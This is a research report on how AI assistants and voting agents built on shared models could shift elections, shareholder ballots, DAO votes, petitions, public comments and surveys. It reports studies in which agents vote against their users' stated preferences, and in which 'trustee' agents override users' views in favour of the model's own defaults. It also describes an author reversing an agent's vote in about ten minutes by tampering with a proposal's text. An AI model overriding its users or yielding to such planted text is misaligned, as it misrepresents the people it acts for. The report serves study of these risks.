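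The usage share in step 3 is also uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their choice. If all of them left the choice open, the lead would change by 0.5 points before any of the effect fades.

The 40% in step 4 comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who questioned people again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. This fading matters a lot for a campaign that talks to voters in September, but much less for someone who asks an assistant ten minutes before voting. Step 3 is therefore the better estimate for that person.

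Rand's figures give a rough ceiling for the effect of deliberate steering. If one in 25 users switched to the developer's favoured candidate and nobody switched the other way, the candidate's share among users would rise by 4 points and the lead by 8. Under the same 10% and 50% assumptions, the lead in the whole electorate would change by 0.4 points. If one in ten users switched, it would change by 1 point.

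### What voting advice applications do to votes

Voting advice applications have advised voters for much longer than chatbots have. *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which found significant effects on turnout and vote choice. In the Netherlands, 40% of voters used one of these applications before the 2006 election, and a study of that election found a substantial effect on party choice, especially among undecided voters.

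Sevi's chatbot had little effect on party choice. This is compatible with the Dutch finding because a Dutch voter can move to a neighbouring party that shares most of her views, whereas an American usually has to switch to the opposing party. Sevi also suggests that polarisation made young Americans reluctant to align with any party. AI advice may therefore move more votes between similar parties, or in primaries and local races without party labels, than between a Democrat and a Republican.

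Advice can also strengthen a choice a voter has already made. *The role of vote advice application in direct-democratic opinion formation* describes research on the Brexit referendum in which people whose result matched their voting intention were more likely to act on that intention. Even without changing anyone's choice, such advice can help the side whose supporters it confirms more often.

### Why real effects may be smaller or larger

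The main reason to expect smaller effects in everyday use than in experiments is that people may pay less attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily keep up a long, fact-filled political discussion outside a survey. During a campaign, voters also encounter advertisements, news and relatives that disagree with the chatbot, while an experiment usually exposes them to a single source. Firm partisans are unlikely to change their views much, and those who notice a slant may stop using the product. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, Trump supporters who kept or strengthened their preference ended up with a worse opinion of AI.

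Unlike experimental participants, real users choose their assistant and may consult it for years. Trust seems to matter, since participants who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, compared with 1.0 point among the more sceptical. Many participants wanted to continue the conversation, and repeated exposure could add to the effect or renew it before it fades.

Obscure ballot items probably leave the most room for influence, because voters have no firm opinion and hear few rival messages. Fisher and colleagues got the same results when they looked only at people who had no prior knowledge of the topic. But knowledge may protect voters less than expected, since Aldahoul and Ibrahim found that people who followed the news or were interested in politics moved just as much as others.

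All these experiments measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind. A voter who has never heard of the candidates for county commissioner has no opinion to change and may vote for whoever the assistant suggests. The follow rate could be far higher in such a race than in a presidential one.

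## How faithfully AI agents vote for their users

When an agent casts the vote itself, it doesn't have to persuade anyone, so the developer's influence among its users depends only on the open share and the tilt. The developer affects both at every stage, from the questions the agent asks its user to what the agent does when the answers don't settle a vote.

### How a voting agent works

In a Stanford class in 2026, thirty students trained agents to vote for them on shareholder proposals. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a system with most of the parts any voting agent needs.

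1. The agent collects preferences. Anthropic's Claude interviewed each student about how they would vote and why.
2. It stores them. The software wrote each student's answers to a file.
3. It predicts a vote. The software put the whole file in the system prompt, and the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read a proposal and returned a vote with its reasons.
4. It casts the vote or proposes it to the user.
5. The user corrects mistakes, ideally before the vote counts.

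The students didn't retrain the model, so the agent's only information about a student was in the file. Where the file gave no guidance, the model used its default.

Students found different ways to fill the gaps. After about twenty questions, one noticed that her agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, such as labour and inequality. She told it to ask ten questions she would find hard, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. Another student had the agent argue with his answers. A third asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on matters he hadn't mentioned. Asking this lets a user see the agent's default positions before it votes on them.

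Users may also distort their answers. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses how people decide strategically what to reveal to an AI representative. For example, an investor who expects a fund to average everyone's views might exaggerate her own to pull the average closer to her real views.

The students had voted on ten real proposals before the class, without knowing that their votes would be used to test the agents. On average, the agents matched 62% of these votes. Hall and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from coin flips, but a simple rule could beat 50% too. If two thirds of the students had voted yes on each proposal, an agent that always voted yes would have matched 67% without knowing anything about its user. The two agents that matched all ten votes belonged to the student who asked for hard questions and the one who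 wanted a debate. Both methods seem sensible, though two students are too few to show that they work. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and current ones may do better.

Some of the disagreement may have come from the students, who often didn't know what they thought about a proposal. Sometimes Claude stated a principle that felt right once they read it, but other times they felt it was doing the thinking for them. If a student changed two of her ten answers a week later, even an agent that predicted her new answers perfectly would match only eight of the old ones.

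A *digital twin* is a model built to predict one person's choices. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested twins on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs drawn at random from 67 policies in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. The twins did better than a rule that assigned left-wing volunteers all of Lula's policies and right-wing volunteers all of Bolsonaro's, so they had learned something about their users beyond which side they were on.

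### Whether users correct their agents

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents discuss political and other questions for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the answers. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks possible group statements, and the site combines all the rankings to pick a winner. Users can change any of this at any time. A weekly email shows each user the action that another model considers most likely to have misrepresented them.

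Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. The similarity of the opinions gives some reason for concern. On a measure where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions.

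The agents seem to fall back on the model's default opinions when their memory of the user doesn't cover an issue. Agents that people hosted elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to each other (0.747), so using several developers' models may not help much. But the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views. Similarity also isn't necessarily error, because agents should give similar opinions when their users agree.

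Users' right to correct their agents limits the developer's influence only if they use it, and fewer than one in ten did on Habermolt. A late correction there has little effect, because it changes what the agent writes in future but not the opinions it has already given in similar discussions.

In a second experiment, the Stanford students' agents could trade tokens for each other's votes on three proposals, and the students could not correct them. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences without giving a clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. She suspected that she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. An interview that collects only yes and no answers doesn't record the strength of a person's beliefs, which matters when an agent has to compromise.

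### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish *delegates*, who vote as their constituents would, from *trustees*, who vote for what they judge to be in their constituents' interest, even if the constituents disagree. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them. An AI agent can be either, and a small change in its instructions, from "vote as I would" to "vote for what is best for me", may turn it from a delegate into a trustee.

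Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four models vote for 100 invented Americans, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a yes and a no would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in the short and the long term. The researchers then combined the scores:

value of an option = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

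α is the weight on the short term. Suppose a model judges that a rent cap would be worth 80 to a tenant in the short term and 40 in the long term, and that rejecting it would be worth 50 and 60. The trustee votes yes if α is above 0.4 and no if it is below. The tenant's opinions and circumstances are the same either way, so whoever sets α decides her vote. In a second version, the model scored six five-year periods and the researchers discounted the later ones.

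They also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without giving it a voter's biography. On contested policies, such as universal healthcare and longer prison terms, trustees that gave most weight to the long term agreed with the model's own view more often than delegates did.

| Model | Delegate's agreement with the default | Long-term trustee's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
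| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Most of the overall shift came from voters who disagreed with the models. Republicans' votes matched the models' default 19% of the time under delegates and 62% under trustees, while the match for Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. On the minimum wage, however, Claude Sonnet's trustee moved away from its default.

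If the delegates voted as these people wanted, the trustees had a tilt of 33 points on immigration. A trustee can also overrule its user's clearly stated opinion, so the open share rises towards 100%. In the rent-cap example, where 20% of voters use the model, trustees with that tilt would move the result by 6.6 points, or 3.3 points if they decided only the half of choices that users had left open.

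The best argument for trustees is that they may know more than their users. On questions where experts largely agree, such as the safety of vaccines and genetically modified food, most models sided with the experts more often as trustees than as delegates. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But every model's default already matched the experts on these questions. A trustee would have voted the same way whether it weighed the evidence or merely followed its default, so the test can't show which it did.

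The four models are well out of date, and because the voters were invented, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted their choices correctly or the trustees served them well. The experiment is still good evidence that asking a model to judge people's interests lets its own views influence its votes more. A user might reasonably want a trustee for a technical question about water treatment and a delegate for a vote on abortion, but she would need to know which kind of agent she was using.

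### Why accuracy doesn't reveal tilt

Developers and researchers usually report how often an agent's votes match its user's, which leaves out the direction of the errors. Suppose 100 people are evenly split on a rent cap, and 80% of their agents vote as their users would. The vote stays tied if the 20 errors are divided equally between the two sides, but the cap passes 70 to 30 if all 20 errors turn a no into a yes.

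| | Errors balance | All errors favour yes |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters whose agents vote no | 10 | 0 |
| Opponents whose agents vote yes | 10 | 20 |
| Correct votes | 80 | 80 |
| Result | 50–50 | 70–30 |

The error rate is the sum of the first two rows, and the tilt is the difference between them. The tilt therefore can't exceed the error rate, which is 20 points for agents that are right 80% of the time. Within that limit, accuracy is a poor guide to the tilt. If users were split 50–50, agents that were 90% accurate but always erred towards yes would produce a 60–40 result. Agents that were right only 62% of the time would keep the result at 50–50 if their errors cancelled out.

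Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, measured both accuracy and tilt using real voters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model the age, gender, race, education, ideology and political interest of Americans who had reported how they voted in 2012, 2016 or 2020. For 2020, Claude predicted about 85% of votes correctly, so its errors could have tilted the result by up to 15 points. The actual tilt was 3 points, towards Trump.

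That figure was small because Claude's errors for men and women partly cancelled out. It put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. These errors would not cancel out in a trade union whose members were nearly all men, so a test on the general population may not show what the agent would do in a particular organisation.

Asking Claude again didn't help either, because it gave the same vote in all five attempts for more than 99% of people, so its errors were correlated rather than random. Telling Claude not to under-represent people's racial or ethnic communities made the largest racial error worse. Its 2020 estimate for Native Americans went from 12 points too Democratic to 26, though the sample included only 89 Native Americans. Removing gender from the profiles worked better, cutting the largest gender error from 10.7 to 6.2 points with no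 significant loss of accuracy. But removing race left the Democratic share among Black voters 18.5 points too low. There seems to be no general rule about which facts an agent should have, so developers need to test each one.

In the Llama model's results for 2012, a developer who chose the more accurate of two prompts would have picked the one that distorted the result more. With the basic prompt, the model was right 78.6% of the time and tilted 8.3 points towards Mitt Romney. A prompt that separated evidence about the individual from evidence about their community lowered accuracy to 75.7% but reduced the tilt to 1.9 points.

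### AI agents and shareholder ballots

Kekst CNC, a communications consultancy, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity on nearly 50 proxy fights, contests in which an activist investor tries to replace some of a company's directors. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026) report that the models backed the activist in 45% of cases and the company in 37%, and divided the seats between the two sides in 18%. The companies won outright in 59% of the contests. The proxy advisory firms ISS and Glass Lewis have backed management in about 55% of recent proxy fights.

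Ervine (2026) notes in *Proxy Voting* that the models received no voting policy, so their answers show the defaults an ordinary shareholder might get by asking. A small fund that switched from following ISS to following a chatbot would back management roughly 19 percentage points less often. The change could be larger for individual investors, who have traditionally favoured management.

The models differed more than they do on political questionnaires. Gemini backed the company in 23% of cases, while Perplexity did so in 41%. In 38% of the contests, at least one model changed its vote when Kekst repeated the question. But each of the four models voted more than half of the time to give the activist at least one seat.

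Kekst ran the test after the contests were over, so the models could find the proxy advisers' recommendations and perhaps the results. Among answers that backed a company, the most common reason was an adviser's support, which appeared in 71% of them. An investor who replaces ISS with a chatbot may therefore still get ISS's opinion second-hand. Kekst sells advice to companies in such contests, so it benefits if they worry about AI.

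In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Andrew Hall, who taught the Stanford class, describes trying to imitate ISS by writing its principles into a system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4. He tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals, and with the right prompt, the model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. The students' agents did much worse, probably in part because ISS publishes its rules and most people have never written theirs down.

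Small changes to the prompt, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably affected how often the model agreed with the proxy adviser ISS. JPMorgan adopted its Proxy IQ system to become independent of proxy advisers, but Hall argues that someone still has to choose the principles the system follows.

### Whether investors want to choose

Fund managers already offer investors a simpler way to direct their votes. In BlackRock's Voting Choice and Vanguard's Investor Choice, clients can pick a voting policy from a menu, and the manager applies it to their part of the fund. Few individuals do. Only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. According to Vanguard, more than 82,000 investors had chosen a policy by July 2025, but all participants together held nearly $9 billion of the $264 billion eligible, or about 3%.

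Participation is growing. Vanguard expected more than 10% of clients in the participating funds to take part (Vanguard, 2025), and has since opened the programme to about 22 million investors (Vanguard, 2026). BlackRock's programme began with institutions, and by June 2026 the clients using it held 23% of the eligible assets ($923 billion of $3.96 trillion).

Of the Vanguard investors who chose a voting policy, 65% picked one other than the company's own. People who bother to choose are more likely to disagree with the default, so the figure would probably be lower among other investors. It still suggests that many of them would vote differently from their fund.

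A menu of voting policies also represents people only roughly. The Ash Center's *How Well Do Voting Choice Policies Represent Investor Preferences?* reports on a survey in which 3,485 people gave their views on corporate issues such as emissions targets and lobbying. Researchers compared the answers with 14 policies that fund managers offer. Even the best policy for each person matched their views only 76.7% of the time on average. Investors might not pick the best policy for them, so an AI agent wouldn't need to be perfect to represent them better than a policy they chose from the menu.

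*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents to represent a fund's investors. Each agent would interview an investor, update its record from time to time, and estimate the probability that the investor would support a given proposal. The fund would weight these estimates by the size of each investment and add them up. It could use the probabilities as they are or first round each one to a yes or a no.

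Rounding each agent's estimate to a yes or no vote can create a large tilt. Suppose the agents know little about their investors and correctly estimate that each has a 60% chance of supporting a proposal. Adding up the probabilities gives the correct result of 60% for yes. Rounding counts every investor as a yes and gives 100%, a tilt of 40 points, even though yes was the best guess for each person. Rounding distorts the result most when agents know little about their investors, which would usually be the case if investors spent as little time training an agent as they now spend choosing a policy.

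Models may turn a group's lean toward one candidate into a unanimous vote without being told to. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude only a voter's gender, it assigned every man to one candidate and every woman to the other in all 20 attempts. The resulting gender gap was 18 times as large as the real one.

### AI agents in DAOs

DAOs are a natural place to try voting agents because turnout in their votes is often well below 10%. Members of Arbitrum, a large crypto project, have proposed personal AI voting agents, and the company NEAR is building AI delegates.

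*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, now an old model, and could read the proposal, forum discussions, market data and the votes so far. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, and 91.7% of the time without the discussions and vote counts.

Most of these proposals were easy to predict because the winning option typically received about 99% of the votes. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had at most 60%, the agent matched the result only 54% of the time. An agent is most likely to change the outcome of these close votes, so the 92.5% figure is weak evidence of how it would perform when its vote mattered.

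The agent also didn't represent any particular member. Its instructions were to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, which makes it a trustee for the whole DAO, so a member who wanted to sell her tokens next month might prefer something else. Predicting a vote's result well is a different skill from representing a person. *Can AI be an unbiased proxy advisor*, an article from the corporate governance research network ECGI, likewise reports that an AI recommendation predicted shareholder support better than a favourable ISS recommendation alone, which would not help an investor in the minority.

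Without an agent, even an imperfect one, users often wouldn't vote at all. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI representation can bring a result closer to what full turnout would have produced, if it stands in for people who want to take part but lack the time, skills or trust, and not for those who abstain on purpose. This is a good argument for agents in DAOs as long as the agents' errors balance. If the errors favor one side, low turnout increases their effect on the result. For example, if members holding 8% of the tokens cast their own votes and agents running on one model vote another 2%, a fifth of all votes cast come from that model.

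### When outsiders learn what sways a model

A proposal's supporters, as well as the developer, can tilt a common model, because they usually write the text an agent has to read before it votes. Hall trained a personal agent on Claude Opus 4.5 and gave it a contentious proposal that asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks. The agent recommended voting no, for reasons Hall agreed with. Hall then took about ten minutes to find a way to tamper with the text so that the agent recommended voting yes. In Hall's experience, advanced models often recognise such tampering, but not always.

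The model imitating ISS was harder to sway than the same model without ISS's principles, although Hall still reversed its vote on one proposal by adding claims about other investors' support. Detailed instructions therefore seem to protect users from misleading text as well as from the model's defaults. Gudiño-Rosero also found that reasoning made models more resistant to such attacks in simulated group discussions.

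An outsider who misleads one person's agent gains one vote. If a million people let agents that run on the same model vote for them on the rent cap, the same text could affect all of those agents. Suppose the agents would have split evenly, but the text makes them all vote yes. With ten million voters, the yes share would rise by 5 percentage points. If the text swayed only one in five of the agents that would have voted no, the yes share would still rise by 1 point. The outsider would need no access to the developer's systems, and the developer might never notice.

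Much of this influence would be legal and hard to distinguish from ordinary campaigning. Companies have long lobbied the proxy adviser ISS, and Kekst already advises them to treat each AI model as a proxy adviser with its own preferences. Kekst found that press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the models cited, against 6% for leading business media, and suggests studying whether companies should issue more of them. Sponsors of a ballot measure could go further and privately test many wordings on the most popular models before filing one, which they could never have done with the voters themselves.

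A shared model also makes such weaknesses easier to repair, because a developer that discovers one can fix it for every user at once. If people used many different agents, each attack would affect fewer votes, but someone would have to find and fix the problem in each agent.

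## Petitions, public comments and surveys answered through an assistant

Unlike an election, a petition or public consultation usually has no fixed list of eligible people and no rule that turns the count into a decision. Anyone may take part, few people do, and officials decide for themselves what the response means.

When a US agency proposes a rule, it invites the public to comment. Marcum and Paine note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law requires the agency to consider the substance of the arguments, but not how many comments it gets. Stuart Shapiro, a former White House budget official, says in Stat News' *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026) that comment periods are "not a plebiscite".

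High comment counts still attract attention. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on that grantmaking proposal as a sign of public interest, but *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) puts the true figure at just over 164,000. The government's website had let commenters who attached a file say they represented up to 999,999 people.

The wording of comments also matters. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) matched 42.3 million comments to the rules that 44 federal agencies proposed and adopted between 2016 and 2026. Agencies took wording directly from about 11% of the comments on provisions they changed and from 26% of the comments on provisions they added.

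A developer's default can influence petitions, public comments and surveys in ways that it can't influence an election. The assistant may mention some causes and not others, make it easier for one side to submit, or give everyone the same arguments.

### Which causes an assistant mentions

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users and two petitions are open, one for a rent cap and one against it. If 1% of users would sign each petition unprompted, each gets 10,000 signatures. If the assistant mentions only the petition for the cap, and 2% of users sign that one, it gets 20,000 signatures while the other still gets 10,000. Nobody's opinion has changed, because the extra signers already supported the cap but wouldn't have looked for a petition.

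In a referendum with a million voters, 10,000 people switching from no to yes would raise the yes share by 1 percentage point. Here, 10,000 extra signers raise the cap's share of the signatures from 50% to 67%, because few other people signed either petition. The effect is smaller if many signers don't use the assistant. If four million other residents also signed each petition at the 1% rate, the cap would have 60,000 signatures and the other petition 50,000.

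Mentioning both petitions would restore the tie if both sides respond equally. But if forty petitions are open, an assistant can't list them all in reply to a question about rent, so it needs a rule for choosing. Listing the most popular first would help whichever petition was already ahead, much as sorting DAO delegates by their tokens helps the largest ones. No study has measured how an assistant's choice of causes affects signatures on real petitions, and the 2% in this example is an assumption.

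### A shared writing tool on Change.org

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. It ran on an OpenAI model with the same instructions for everyone. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australians did. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions and compared how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks.

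The tool wrote more than half of the petitions that people published while they had access to it. The median petition had been 110 words long and grew by about 54 words. The average similarity between two petitions rose by 23%. "Stop" and "let" had been the most common verbs in titles, but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. Raters found the new petitions better written and more persuasive, yet these petitions were no more likely to get a comment or reach ten signatures.

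The number of people writing petitions didn't rise either. This is some evidence that a developer can't greatly strengthen one side just by making petitions easier to write, perhaps because anyone who starts a petition is already committed. Signing takes much less commitment, so making it easier could have more effect. Corpus and colleagues also didn't test whether some causes gained more than others, as they would if a developer's model favored them. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could no longer start a petition without the AI tool.

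An assistant can also hinder one side by refusing to write its submissions. In Anthropic's latest even-handedness test, Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of political requests. If both sides asked equally often and every refusal went to the same side, that side would lose about 4% of its drafts, and some of those users would write their own. An assistant could have a much larger effect by being selective about what it mentions.

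### Writing with an assistant that takes a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. A second group saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good or that it is bad. This second group was about twice as likely to argue the model's side as people who wrote alone, even though they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

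Participants' opinions also moved. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Only 30% of participants recognised that the model's suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions contradicted their own view, and only 10% did when the suggestions agreed with it.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people, in which both the writing and the writers' attitudes again moved towards the model's position. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They shifted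 even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Some participants got a warning about the bias before they wrote and others learned of it immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. The experiments measured only short-term effects.

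Writers may miss an assistant's influence because they feel in charge of the text. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions had become a central part of writing and left less room for people's own ideas, but writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

If these results carry over to petitions and comments, a slanted assistant would affect both what officials read and what the writer later thinks. However, the researchers made their models far more one-sided than an ordinary assistant is likely to be. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the model's complete sentences took the assigned side. The results are therefore better evidence of what a developer could do on purpose than of how assistants with default settings affect people now.

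### What ordinary assistants change

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that had no instructions to take a side. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version of each paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's version only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own.

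About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On 100-point scales, they judged the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, but 3.7 points less angry. No two models had significant effects in opposite directions. An official who uses such texts to gauge public feeling would overestimate how certain people are and underestimate how angry they are.

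This distortion does not inherently favor either political side. If both sides use assistants equally, both will seem more extreme, but the balance between them may not change. A side that uses them more could gain an advantage, because the AI versions also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more than the human versions did.

The distortion was largest when users gave the model little to work with. It averaged 10.5 points across 20 scales when the model received only a number showing how much the user agreed with the proposal, and 6.0 points when the model improved a full paragraph. An instruction to preserve the writer's stance had no clear effect. Röttger and colleagues then had the model write several versions and picked the one closest to the writer's stance. This halved the exaggeration, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text fell from 59% to 49%, which gives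 developers little commercial reason to fix the distortion.

### What models tell a government agency by default

Spangher and colleagues also tested what five models, including GPT-5, write when someone asks how a proposed federal rule should change. They compared the answers with comments people had submitted on 558 sets of proposals. Outright opposition made up 5.1% of the models' claims but 30.4% of the human ones. GPT-5 mini suggested modifying the rule in 86% of its claims, about twice the human rate, and mostly made points about procedure.

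When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government bodies or industry and least often with labour unions. The difference was small for GPT-5, which agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61% of the time. Llama 3.3 agreed with government bodies 47% of the time and with unions 26% of the time. About three quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Telling the models to argue more like labour advocates did not close the gap.

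The models did not name a side because nobody had given them one. A nurse who tells an assistant that she opposes a staffing rule will presumably get a comment that opposes it. But if she asks only for help responding to the proposal, she may request a small procedural change when she would otherwise have told the agency to drop the rule, and she may not notice the omission. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) found in an experiment that AI help made comments easier to write and raised their quality ratings, but did not improve people's understanding of the policy.

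An agency that follows the law needs to hear a good argument only once, so if an assistant gives 5,000 people the same argument, the last 4,999 comments add little substance. If the assistant leaves out a safety problem, one union's letter can still raise it. Omissions matter more on obscure rules, because half of the provisions that attract any comments get no more than two, and nobody else may raise the problem. No study has measured whether a developer's default has ever changed the outcome of a real consultation.

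### Organised campaigns are a different problem

In the best-documented case of AI-assisted mass comments, a campaign chose which side the comments would support. In June 2025 the air regulator for much of Southern California was considering rules to phase out gas heaters. More than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* reports that the board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

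Staff contacted about 175 of the senders. Three of the five who replied said they had not sent a comment, but five replies are far too few to estimate how many comments were false. Planning Magazine reports that the regulator never definitively concluded that AI wrote the comments. The result would have been reversed if two board members had changed sides, but it isn't clear that the comments swayed anyone. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate.

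Investigators can find the organiser of a campaign like this. If an assistant favoured one argument by default, thousands of unconnected people would make that argument in their own names, each believing it to be their own. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require labels on mass comments. Labels could help officials discount an organised campaign, but the requirement would be hard to apply to unconnected individuals.

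It's also unclear how common AI-written comments are. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen them out. In Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a detection tool classified 91% of 144 comments to the US communications regulator as fully human. Those comments came mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so they are weak evidence about the general public. A large number of comments is not by itself evidence of AI use. Marcum and Paine found that the average number of comments per year on the government's main website rose from about 279,000 in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, but chatbots were not widely available for most of the second period.

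### When an assistant answers the survey

Survey researchers choose or weight respondents to correct for who takes part, but they assume that respondents answer for themselves. *Who Answered This Survey?* distinguishes fraud, in which one operator runs hundreds of fake accounts, from delegation. Its example of delegation is a tired store manager in Miami who starts a paid survey, reaches a question about the country's most important problem and has his browser's agent answer the rest. The manager is a real person with views of his own, but the agent may have no information about them.

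Most leading models lean left on this kind of questionnaire, so such an agent's answers will probably lean left too if it knows nothing about its user.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* describes tests that separate people from AI agents. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed the tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. After correcting for people who fail, agents would account for roughly 4% of respondents on the best platform and 40% on the worst. If the agents' answers about a rent cap differed from people's by 20 points, measured support would be off by 0.8 points on the best platform and 8 points on the worst. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and a larger sample would reduce that margin but not the error caused by agents.

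This calculation assumes every agent uses the same default, but some belong to fraudsters who give them other instructions. Some researchers also think the problem is smaller. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of chatbots so far, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings about contaminated surveys overstate the danger. Both research teams include employees of Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, but they could still be right about well-run platforms.

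Shared defaults can distort the spread of survey answers as well as the average. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models answered as invented people. GPT-3.5 exaggerated partisan and racial hostility about sevenfold, and other models shifted towards socially acceptable answers on sensitive topics. The models' answers also varied too little, so a survey filled with them could show two uniform, hostile camps where real opinion was mixed.

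Developers already influence whether agents answer surveys at all. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents that operate a web browser often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys not meant for them. That default protects the survey from the model's opinions. But if the store manager gives up when his agent refuses, his opinion isn't counted either.

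## Rules and designs that limit a developer's influence

A developer or a government can reduce the shift by lowering any of the four quantities in the formula: how many voters rely on one model, how many choices they leave to it, how many of its answers they copy, and how much those answers favour an option. Because the formula multiplies the four, halving any one of them halves the shift.

### Changes to the assistant

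| Design | What it lowers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to recommend | Follow rate | Help for voters who know little about the choice |
| Presenting both sides | Tilt | Weak arguments get as much room as strong ones |
| Asking more questions | Open share | The user's time |
| Abstaining when instructions don't settle a vote | Follow rate | Votes that nobody casts |
| Showing the reasons | Follow rate, if users spot bad reasons | More to read |
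| Requiring confirmation | Follow rate | Much of the convenience of delegation |
| Offering several voting policies or models | Open share, and each model's usage share | The effort of choosing |

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) barred AI providers in March 2026 from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks, ahead of that October's election. Its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) also forbids them to favour or disfavour anyone, directly or indirectly.

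The first tests found little compliance with the ban. Weeks after the ban, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the best candidates, and all three ranked them, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). One of ChatGPT's top two was a governor who had already ruled out running. *Boca de IA* (2026), by the Rio de Janeiro technology institute ITS Rio, tested seven chatbots and found that the average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% in March, before the ban, to 78% in May.

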